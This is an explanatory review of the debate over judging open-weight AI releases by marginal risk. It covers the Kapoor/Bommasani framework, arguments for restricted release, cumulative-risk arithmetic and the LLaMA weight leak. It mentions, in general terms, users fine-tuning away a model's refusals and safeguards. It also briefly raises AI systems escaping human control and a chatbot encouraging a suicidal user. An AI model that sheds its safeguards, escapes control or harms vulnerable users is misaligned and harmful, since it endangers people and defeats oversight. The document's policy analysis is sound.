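# Objections to judging open-weight AI models by their marginal risk

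## What marginal risk means and what its critics propose instead

Chatbots and image generators run on foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains at great expense and that people then adapt to many tasks. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and change the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

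Open weights let universities study a model, let small firms build on it and let a hospital run it without sending patient data to anyone. They are also available to people who want to run scams, break into computer networks or develop weapons, and the developer has little power to monitor those people or cut them off. By late 2023 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom were all considering how to treat such models. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023), by a group centred on Stanford and Princeton, proposed judging them by their marginal risk. It argued that the critical question is how far open models increase risk relative to closed models or older technologies such as search engines.

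Marginal risk is therefore a difference:

marginal risk = risk in the world with the release − risk in the baseline world

The baseline is the state of the world the analyst compares the release against. Total risk is the risk from all available models and other tools together. A release can add almost nothing to a high total or a great deal to a low one. Some early readers took "marginal" to mean "minor" and protested that the victims of AI-assisted fraud would disagree. The proponents replied that they were only comparing the risk with that of closed models and technology like the internet. They did not claim the risk was low, and agreed that someone should assess it in advance.

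### Grades of release

Developers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Bommasani and colleagues arranged them as a gradient with seven levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the same levels with newer examples.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Examples |
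|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Pi (Inflection), Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests to the model from other software | GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also train the model further through the developer's interface | GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights available | Download the model and run it on any suitable computer | Llama 2 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
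| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also inspect how the developer built it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without restrictions | Use, change and share all of it freely | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which can change what the model will do. The last three rows of the table are open-weight releases. Restricted release means any release that withholds the weights or limits who gets them. This includes gated download, which is not in the table, where the developer gives the weights to recipients it has vetted. Most downloadable models are not strictly "open source", though many people use the term for all of them. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, restricts use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

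Closed models come with safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. Bommasani and colleagues warned against overestimating these safeguards. Attackers could get past the safeguards of the closed models of 2023 as well, so a comparison that treats closed release as safe starts from a false baseline.

### The framework of 2024

The full method appeared two months after the policy brief, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins with five properties that distinguish open-weight models. Its 25 authors were mostly from universities, but some worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

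The first property is broader access. A developer may try to limit who gets the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. In March 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked. Some people still lack the skill or computing power to use them. The second property is greater customisability. Users who have the weights can fine-tune a model, compress it, remove parts of it or train away its refusals. The third is that people can adapt and run the model locally, which matters to hospitals and banks that are not allowed to share their data. Fourth, the developer cannot rescind access, because it cannot delete other people's copies. Fifth, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use, though this depends partly on where the model runs. Companies that host open models for paying customers know which models they run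 and could cooperate with the developer, but nobody can monitor a model on a private machine.

These properties produce the benefits as well as the risks. Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models let people outside a few companies decide what model behaviour is acceptable, and that they improve innovation, science, transparency and competition. They qualified each of these benefits. For instance, releasing weights alone does not reveal what data went into a model or make the market for AI chips less concentrated.

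"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judges risks using a method borrowed from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time through six steps. Spear-phishing, which means sending scam emails tailored to each victim, is a convenient example because the paper grades a 2023 study of it by Julian Hazell.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, with what resources. Hazell did this clearly: low-skilled fraudsters plan the campaign and leave the writing to a language model.
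2. Existing risk. The analyst establishes how much of this harm occurs without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no estimate of their overall toll on society.
3. Existing defences. These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws. Hazell mentioned some and did not analyse how well they work.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given the first three steps, the analyst asks what open models add. Do the emails get past filters that stop other scams? Would a closed model have refused to write them? Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of how open models would beat existing defences.
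5. Ease of defence. Defenders respond to new risks, sometimes with the same models, so the analyst has to anticipate that response. Hazell discussed AI-based defences without testing whether anyone needed them.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as forecasts of how capable models will become or how cheap they will be to run. Hazell left such assumptions unstated, including the possibility that scam emails were cheap to write already.

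The fourth step is the hardest, as phishing shows. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the text of a phishing email is usually harmless and the danger lies in the malware that comes with it. A closed model that refused to write persuasive personal emails would also refuse marketers. But the company running a closed model can see all of an account's requests and ban a customer who asks for thousands of variations. How much this helps is an empirical question that Hazell's study did not answer.

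The fourth step also depends most on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allowed comparison with the status quo and with "other (possibly hypothetical) baselines", such as a more restricted release (for example, access through an API). An analyst can therefore ask what publishing the weights adds compared with offering the same model through an API. This may differ greatly from what the model adds to a search engine or to the open models already in circulation. A baseline can be fixed, for instance at the technology of 2023, or it can move as new models come out. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent about which kind they use. The second and third steps of the framework describe a world without open models. That suits a question about open models as a class, but it fits less well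 when a company is deciding whether to release one more, because open models already exist.

### What the survey and the worked cases found

Kapoor and colleagues picked seven kinds of misuse that people had linked to open models, chose one earlier study of each, and graded it on the six steps. On the fourth step, they found no acceptable evidence of marginal risk in the studies of phishing, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some in the studies of voice-cloning scams and non-consensual intimate imagery. Only a study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and co-authors, satisfied every step. Thiel's team measured the starting point (less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated), traced most of the generated images to the openly available Stable Diffusion models, and reviewed each defence and its weaknesses.

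The seven studies are a small sample, and most were not designed to measure marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues did not require them to compare open models with anything. They also stressed that incompleteness does not make a study flawed, but that an incomplete study does not show on its own that open models have increased the risk to society. The survey therefore established that evidence was scarce, but not that the risks were small. The policy brief had made the same reservation.

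For several threats, Bommasani and colleagues had a positive reason to expect little marginal risk, because the bottleneck lies elsewhere. They argued that a propagandist's main difficulty is getting false stories in front of people, which platforms control. Wikipedia and published reports already supply some of the instructions for making a biological weapon, and someone who has the instructions still needs equipment and laboratory experience. In such cases the researchers preferred controls downstream of the model, such as screening the customers of companies that sell genetic sequences.

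The 2024 paper then applied all six steps to two threats. The first was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security holes in other software. Long before language models, attackers had fuzzers, which bombard a program with malformed inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. Defenders run the same tools on their own code and pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They also doubted that a closed model would stop such users, since a request to find the bug in a piece of code usually comes from someone who wants to fix it. When they pasted in code containing a recently published flaw, ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both spotted it. The authors rated the marginal risk as low.

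As their sixth step requires, the authors listed the assumptions behind that rating. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The rating covered the models of early 2024. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported, citing AI companies' security analyses, that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. This finding does not separate open from closed models, so it does not overturn the rating, but it does mean that the rating cannot be applied to newer models without repeating the analysis.

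By contrast, the paper judged the marginal risk considerable in its second case, digitally altered intimate images of people who have not consented. This harm is also older than foundation models. People used Photoshop for it, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler techniques. But a user can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once that user shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can generate more images. Developers of closed image models can enforce guardrails against this, whereas users of open ones can easily get round them. The paper also cited real incidents in which the harm was clear.

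Kapoor and colleagues found that image models pose considerable marginal risk, but they did not conclude that developers should withhold them. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and people will keep misusing the ones already published even if developers withhold new ones. Kapoor and colleagues instead recommended acting against the specially tailored models and the distribution of the images, though they acknowledged that encrypted and anonymous channels limit both.

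The authors acknowledged that their method is not a complete framework for release decisions, because it has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk and does not count what is lost by keeping a model closed. It covers known kinds of misuse and leaves out what they called "unknown unknowns". It can identify where several actors may need to act together to reduce a harm, as when model developers and social media platforms both have a part in stopping abusive images, but it cannot bring about that cooperation. A footnote also excludes scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, which the authors described as speculative.

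### The case for holding some models back

The best-known statement of the opposing position is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which came out a few months before the policy brief and was one of the seven works that Kapoor and colleagues graded. It argued that some models likely to appear in the near future should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially". It defined open-sourcing as giving the public free access to a model's architecture and weights, whatever the licence, and highly capable models as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. It focused mainly on extreme risk, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.

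They conceded that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits for most software and most AI up to then, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But capabilities had often arrived unexpectedly or been discovered only after release, so they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose those risks, and to prepare before anyone could prove it.

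Seger and colleagues then asked whether openness would help attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it usually helps defenders. Flaws are fairly easy to find, so attackers would probably have found them anyway, and patches are quick to write and spread through automatic updates. They doubted that this holds for AI, because a published model gives attackers knowledge and tools that would otherwise be hard to get. Nobody fully understands how the models work, so fixes are slow and partial, and users who like what an unsafe version can do have no reason to install a safer one. Cost also offers little protection, because running a model is much cheaper than training it. By their estimate, the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but answering a 750-word prompt with it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. They called their conclusion tentative because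 the balance varies with each model and each use.

The first consideration in that analysis, which they took from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, is whether an attacker could have obtained the same knowledge without publication. This is effectively marginal-risk reasoning. Both groups accept that the comparison matters, but they disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to reduce the uncertainty first, with further policy interventions to be considered if the marginal risks proved large enough, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted developers to hold back a potentially dangerous model until a rigorous assessment supported its release. When Kapoor and colleagues marked down the cybersecurity discussion by Seger's group for citing no incidents caused by open models, they were judging a warning about future models by present evidence.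 The criticism was partly fair, since the discussion also described its threat very broadly and named no attackers.

The two groups also differ on models less capable than the most advanced ones of the day. If a far stronger closed model is already on sale, a weaker open one may add little risk. Seger and colleagues advised caution even then, arguing that a dangerous model does not become harmless because a better one exists.

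Their third argument was that restricted release could deliver much of what people want from openness. They looked at three aims.

They proposed outside scrutiny through independent audits, red teams (specialists who attack a model before release), and research APIs that give trusted investigators deeper access than ordinary customers. Developers could also pay members of the public to report safety failures. OpenAI had tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, though few described problems its own testers had missed. Another option was staged release, in which a developer releases successively larger versions of a model through an API and watches how people use each one. If the developer has to add many safety measures between stages, that is a sign that open release would lead to misuse, because users of the open version could remove those measures.

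To advance AI, they suggested plugins that the developer or an auditor reviews before publication, gated downloads with "know-your-customer" checks on each recipient's identity and purpose, and large prizes for safety breakthroughs. To spread control over AI, they suggested public deliberation, democratic structures inside the companies, and regulation. They thought open-sourcing helps more people take part in developing AI but does little to give the public influence over AI governance.

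They acknowledged that these measures have drawbacks. Gated weights can leak. Staged release delays the benefits and may cause a careful developer to lose its market. Companies that choose their own auditors and research partners may favour friendly ones, so the authors suggested that an independent body decide on access. They also admitted that openness most benefits people who build new applications, and that some safety research needs nearly full access to a model.

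The recommendations that followed are milder than a call for closure. Developers and governments should recognise that some models will be too risky to open-source at first, but may become safe to release as society's defences improve. Release decisions should rest on rigorous risk assessments that consider what a model could do after fine-tuning. Developers should consider alternatives to open-sourcing, all parties should work on standards for releasing each component of a model, and governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

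### How far the framing spread

Marginal risk moved quickly from a research proposal into official advice. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote on behalf of 96 experts that "high-level consensus" had emerged since May 2024 on evaluating the risks of openness in this way. The January 2025 report treats the comparison as a way to keep interventions proportionate, but says companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk, because many small increases could otherwise add up to an unacceptable one. Bengio also noted that most research on open models still did not evaluate their marginal risk. Later that year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* recommended that policymakers centre their calculations on marginal risk. It applied the idea to foundation models in general and compared them with prior technologies such as search engines,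 a more demanding test than comparing them with recently released models.

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were less enthusiastic about marginal risk. They now describe it as "one approach", call it complex in practice, repeat that individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large total, and no longer mention a consensus. Bommasani, Kapoor and Seger were in the writing groups for both editions, so the change did not come from replacing one camp with the other.

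The evidence needed to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk is still lacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing Kapoor and colleagues, says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation criteria for such models, and most met none. The criteria concern whether developers test for the particular risks of open weights, not whether they measure marginal risk. But a developer that has not tested what its model can do in other people's hands cannot say how much risk the release adds.

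### The four objections

Advocates of restricted release raise four objections to marginal risk as a test.

- If the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each release can pass by adding only a little to the last one and then become the baseline for the next, a ratchet that lets total risk climb without limit.
- Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that underestimates the marginal risk cannot undo the mistake.
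- Evidence about today's models may say little about more capable ones to come, whose uplift, the improvement they give a person over what other tools allow, could be far greater.
- Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so an assessment of the model as the developer ships it may understate what others will make it do.

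## How risk adds up when the baseline moves with each release

The ratchet objection is that small increases in risk can add up, because a test applied to one release at a time does not limit how many of them get through. How much this matters for open-weight models depends on what each new model adds to the ones people can already download.

### The arithmetic

Let R₀ be the total risk at the start, for instance the chance of a serious attack in a given year, and let dₖ be the amount that the k-th release adds. After n releases the total is:

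Rₙ = R₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

With a moving baseline, an assessor compares each release with the world just before it and accepts the release if dₖ is at most an allowance e. The total increase can then reach n × e after n releases. A fixed baseline keeps the total increase within e, however many models developers put forward, because the assessor compares the world after each release with the world at the start and accepts the release only if Rₙ − R₀ is at most e.

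The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk. Suppose the chance of a serious attack starts at 1.0% a year and each release may add up to 0.2 percentage points above the baseline. If the baseline moves with each release, fifteen releases can each add the full 0.2 points and still be within the allowance, bringing the chance to 4.0%. If the baseline is fixed, the first such release uses up the allowance and the chance stays at 1.2%. The allowance could also be a proportion of the existing risk, which may well be what an assessor has in mind when asking whether a model is "substantially" riskier than the last one. If that allowance is 20% and each release uses all of it, the chance passes 15% with the fifteenth release.

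| Releases | Moving baseline, 0.2 points each | Moving baseline, 20% each | Fixed baseline, 0.2 points in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 15.4% | 1.2% |

These are the highest totals each rule permits, and real totals could be much lower. Models that add no risk leave the total unchanged, however many are released. The total rises only if some releases add risk, the added risk lasts, and the assessor tolerates it or fails to notice it. Added risk is easy to miss, because even an assessor who intends to tolerate no increase will let through whatever the tests cannot detect.

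In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga distinguished a fixed pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available and so moves as new ones are released. They warned that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look incrementally safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. Their three recommendations, none of which requires a pre-AI baseline, were that developers say which kind they use, be more open about risk factors, and be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

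A fixed baseline alone does not solve the problem, because a developer normally tests only its own model against older tools, not the combined effect of every model released since. That test is enough if misusers simply pick the most dangerous model available. But if each additional model brings additional harm, fifteen models that are each within 0.2 points of the 2023 level could together add 3.0 points. The guarantee in the last column of the table holds only if the assessor counts everything released since the baseline date.

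Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to open weights in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They thought comparing a new model with other available models could be useful, but that it shouldn't be the only comparison. An open-weight model stays in the baseline, whereas a dangerous closed model may drop out if its developer shuts off access. They called it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to make open releases depend on comparison with earlier open releases. They also feared that risk would grow exponentially. It would if each release were allowed a proportional increase in risk, as in the table, or if the number of releases rose exponentially. Otherwise, a fixed allowance per release gives only linear growth.

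Raman and colleagues feared that treating every detectable increase in risk as intolerable would discourage developers from running sensitive tests, so they set their bar at a "substantial" increase, meaning more than a detectable one. A 10% improvement in the accuracy of a model's answers, for example, might prompt more testing without stopping a release. This is sensible for a single model, but when each new model becomes the point of comparison, a series of such improvements ratchets up the accepted level of risk.

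At the pace that Paskov and colleagues recorded, developers release fifteen new families of open-weight models every six to seven months. Most of them probably add little risk beyond that of the riskiest model already in circulation, but developers test so little that there is not much evidence about which ones add more.

### Smaller steps, more developers and careless laboratories

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, made a blunter case in a blog post about developers of the most advanced AI in general. He pointed out that an allowance for each release limits how much risk each release adds, but not how fast the total grows. In the illustrative example, a model that adds 1.0 point at once would fail the test, but the same developer could add that much through five releases of 0.2 points each, all in the same month. A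 limit on the rate of increase would close this loophole, though Krueger had not seen anyone propose one. A rate limit for each company would also have to account for the number of companies, because ten companies that each add 1% in a month add 10% between them.

Krueger also compared AI developers with laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Suppose poor security at one laboratory creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Nobody would excuse that laboratory because another was just as careless.

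The comparison is less damaging to marginal risk than it looks. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds 0.99 points, almost as much as it would add on its own. The second laboratory is therefore unacceptable when its marginal risk is calculated correctly. The example refutes a cruder claim, that a laboratory is acceptable if it is no worse than its neighbour. Biosecurity reviewers do occasionally reason in marginal terms, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. If several laboratories already work with a virus, reviewers may consider the risk from one more to be relatively low. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, work under strict regulation.

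Low marginal risk is an excuse only when the harms overlap, so that the damage would probably have happened anyway. Krueger at first estimated that this excuse could not help AI companies much. He reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total, which is too small a reduction to make a risk of human extinction acceptable.

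A reader replied with a counterexample in which three companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. A company that builds one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe by that point. The first company to build one decides the outcome, because a safe system would hold off later unsafe ones. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two companies and 89.28% with three, so the third company adds only 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total.

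Krueger conceded that his estimate was too naive. He noted correctly that it works better when the risk is smaller. If each company's chance of building such a system is 1% instead of 80%, the third company adds about a third of the total risk. He also acknowledged that companies use similar technology, so their risks are correlated, which is another reason his original figure was too high.

The counterexample corrects Krueger's arithmetic but exposes a worse problem with the marginal test. Each of the three companies, taking the other two as given, can truthfully say that it adds 2.88 points. Those contributions add up to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28, so more than 80 points appear in nobody's assessment. The three companies could eliminate all of that risk by agreeing to stop. The reader agreed with Krueger on a related point, that marginal calculations ignore the possibility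 of coordination.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues described a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

### Counting a closed model's ability but not its safeguards

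A baseline can also be wrong on the day the assessor sets it. If the assessor considers only what existing models can do, an open-weight model that matches the best closed model appears to add no risk, even though people who want to misuse the closed model must first get past its safeguards.

Suppose, as another invented example, that 100 people a year try to use AI for a particular kind of attack, and the safeguards on a closed model stop 80 of them. A developer then publishes the weights of an equally able model, whose safeguards any of the 100 can remove. A comparison of ability alone would find no added risk, but 80 more people can now go ahead. If the closed model's safeguards had stopped only five, the error would be small. An assessor therefore has to measure how well the safeguards work rather than assume that they stop everyone or no one.

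OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows why the choice of comparison matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the model on the practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. On this test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. That gap alone does not measure what the release added, because OpenAI could monitor and ban people who used the closed model. The comparison with DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models from Chinese companies, is more useful because anyone could already download them, and they performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

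Comparing open models with other open models corrects the error about safeguards, but each release can still raise the baseline for the next. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article on an AI news site, criticised OpenAI's approach for relying on a moving target and on internal frameworks, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

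An assessment that includes closed models in the baseline as though anyone could misuse them freely also leaves out the value of delay. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time. People who defend computer networks can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before the same hacking ability becomes available without the same safeguards. An open release that matches the strongest closed models ends that period, and a comparison of test scores does not measure this loss.

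Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The framework bases the amount of scrutiny a release needs on how it compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed those models need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, those at the same level need standard evaluations, and those well below need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance.

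This saves effort on models that matter little. But as closed models improve, any given level of ability ranks lower on the scale. A model that would need an outside audit this year could later qualify for simplified testing, even if it would still give a misuser the same capabilities. Tse and colleagues limit this effect. They treat an open-weight model as reaching a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and they would suspend any release that crosses certain red lines.

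### When misusers already have an equivalent

The main reply to the ratchet is that a new model may only substitute for tools that already exist. If people who want to cause harm already have an equally useful tool, another one adds zero to the sum. Tse and colleagues write that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

Williams and colleagues examined the same reasoning in a different case, where a company weakens its own safeguards because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They identified three conditions that must hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same, and doubted all three.

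Misusers can use the competitor's riskier model only if they know about it. Williams and colleagues questioned whether they would, since information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public and people may choose a well-known model even when a less famous one would serve them better. Similarly, a widely publicized open-weight release from a famous company, with detailed instructions, can give an ability to people who had never heard of the obscure model that already had it.

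Switching to the riskier model must also be easy. They expected that it usually would be, but noted that models differ in how hard they are to use and how much computing power they need. Moving from a closed model to an open one, they added, might be relatively hard or expensive. Moving between two open models should generally be easier, which supports the substitution reply. But a new model may match an old one's test scores while running on much cheaper hardware. For someone who could not afford to run the old model, the new one does not replace a model they could already use.

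Finally, the two models must not be more useful together than apart. Williams and colleagues thought this condition unlikely to hold, citing research on how misusers can combine models that are safe individually. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which a group of open models working together outperformed single fine-tuned models on various tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may also use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. These vulnerabilities are harder to find by running the closed models alone, because their providers monitor and control use. An open release could therefore increase the risk from existing closed models.

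So the substitution reply works best when a new open-weight model closely resembles an existing one in ability, running cost and how well known it is, and is much weaker when the supposed equivalent is a closed model.

Substitution also applies mainly to deliberate misuse. Accidents, such as bad health advice or a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, become more common as more people use models with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues expected substitution to fail even more clearly for the risk that AI systems escape human control, since two models that each carry a 1% chance of this could together bring the chance to nearly 2%.

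### How safety standards could erode

Williams and colleagues argued that standards could decline even if companies assessed their marginal risk perfectly, and described two ways this might happen. In a "race to the bottom", the least responsible company in effect sets the baseline. It releases a model with weak safeguards, competitors lower theirs to keep up, and standards fall quickly across the industry. In the "boiling frog" version, several companies each lower their standards by a small amount that looks justified in isolation, and the total decline grows so gradually that nobody reacts.

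They contrasted this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its precautions because a competitor has caused more deaths. Some other industries do use relative standards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves, but it allows no increase in risk, so it can only tighten as technology improves. A new railway signalling system also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those people have already downloaded.

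Several of these critics wrote about developers of advanced AI in general. Krueger discussed companies racing to build systems that could cause human extinction, Chen and Alaga discussed the policies of major developers, and Williams and colleagues discussed companies that might weaken their safeguards. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, so the developer's equivalent decision is whether to publish at all.

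The arithmetic, the loophole of smaller steps and the three conditions for substitution all apply unchanged to open-weight models. The race to the bottom also applies but is worse, because a reckless open release stays in the baseline, while a closed competitor that cut its safeguards can restore them.

One of GovAI's criticisms is weaker when the competitor's model is open-weight. Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could find out how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test both. The argument about loss of control applies least to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues left that risk out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

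### The case for keeping a moving baseline

The most practical defence of marginal risk is that total risk is hard to measure. Williams and colleagues accept this, because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. Other industries set absolute limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a US aviation standard of no more than one failure per billion flight-hours that prevents safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of a member of the public dying is unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant-year. These limits apply to each aircraft or plant, so they do not cap the whole industry's risk, but they do not loosen when another aircraft or plant has an accident. The paper describes such thresholds as ideal for AI but still immature.

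The difficulty of measurement is not a decisive reason to prefer a moving baseline, because an assessor who can measure what each release adds can also keep a running total. But the errors add up too. If the tests miss 0.1 points of risk in each release, the total will be 1.5 points too low after fifteen releases.

One way to avoid a moving baseline is to compare the newest model directly with older tools. Raman and colleagues note that studies of weapons and hacking risks typically already use internet searches as the comparison. Another way is to set a fixed limit on ability, which is easier to measure than risk. For models intended for open release, they suggested a threshold about halfway to human expert level. On the biology test that OpenAI used, the best models of August 2025, some of them open-weight, scored within five percentage points of the estimated expert level. A halfway limit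 on that test would almost certainly have excluded them, even though none of them stands out when compared with the others.

A second argument for using marginal risk is that society adapts between releases. Software companies repair flaws, laboratories that make DNA screen their orders, and people learn to recognise scams. In the illustrative example, if better defences remove 0.2 percentage points of risk after each release, the chance of an attack returns to 1.0% every time. If they remove only 0.1 points, it reaches 2.5% after fifteen releases. Tse and colleagues therefore say that the same model may be acceptable in one society and not in another. They also say that open models can help defenders, but that this lowers the net risk only if defences improve and spread faster than open models improve and reach people who would misuse them.

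There is little evidence that defences are keeping pace. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Industry-linked initiatives had announced funding in the tens of millions of dollars, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. Raman and colleagues observe that physical defences against biological and chemical attacks often take longer and cost more than software patches, so improving defences are a better reason to tolerate a model's hacking ability than its ability to help with pathogens. With a moving baseline, a developer may add the same amount of risk whether or not defences have improved, whereas an assessor who tracks total risk gives credit for better defences only once they exist.

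The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out objections to a fixed baseline in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It acknowledges that marginal assessments may lead to "risk creep", its term for the ratchet. But it says a standard fixed in 2023 could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards, might be impossible to sustain without common rules, and would ignore changes in the threat unrelated to AI. The last objection applies to a comparison with the world as it was in 2023, but not to a limit on today's total risk, which would take such changes into account.

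A release that adds no risk is a harder problem for a fixed baseline. Suppose the illustrative risk has already reached 4.0% when a regulator adopts a limit of 1.2%. A developer then proposes a sixteenth model that is no more dangerous than the fifteenth and would be useful to hospitals. If the regulator refuses, the hospitals go without the model and the risk stays at 4.0%. Even someone who thinks the first fifteen releases were a mistake has little reason to block this one if it really adds no risk.

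Much of the disagreement depends on who is deciding. A developer with no influence over its competitors has to take their models as given, so its own marginal risk is a fair measure of what its choice will do. A regulator, or a group of companies agreeing on a standard, is choosing a rule for the whole series of releases and should consider the total risk under that rule. Krueger said he was criticising the adoption of marginal risk as a norm, not the decisions of particular people. His argument is strongest against the norm, but it does not show that a lone developer would make anyone safer by withholding the sixteenth model.

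Tse and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers judge each release partly by what it adds, and periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. This could catch slow growth in risk that separate assessments miss, but it relies on developers to tighten a standard that their own next release must meet. Williams and colleagues consider unnoticed growth especially plausible if no regulator or other body is monitoring the total risk.

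## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and how much that should count

The ratchet would matter less if developers could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. The developer of a hosted model can update its safety filters or shut the whole system down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A developer that publishes the weights gives up both powers, along with the ability to monitor and ban users. It can still publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

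### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost this control over its first LLaMA model when the files leaked. It had approved researchers' access case by case, but according to CyberScoop, a security news site, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan in early March 2023. The files then spread by torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so there was no central server to switch off. Meta said it would carry on with open research (Guzman 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*), and in July it published Llama 2 for general download.

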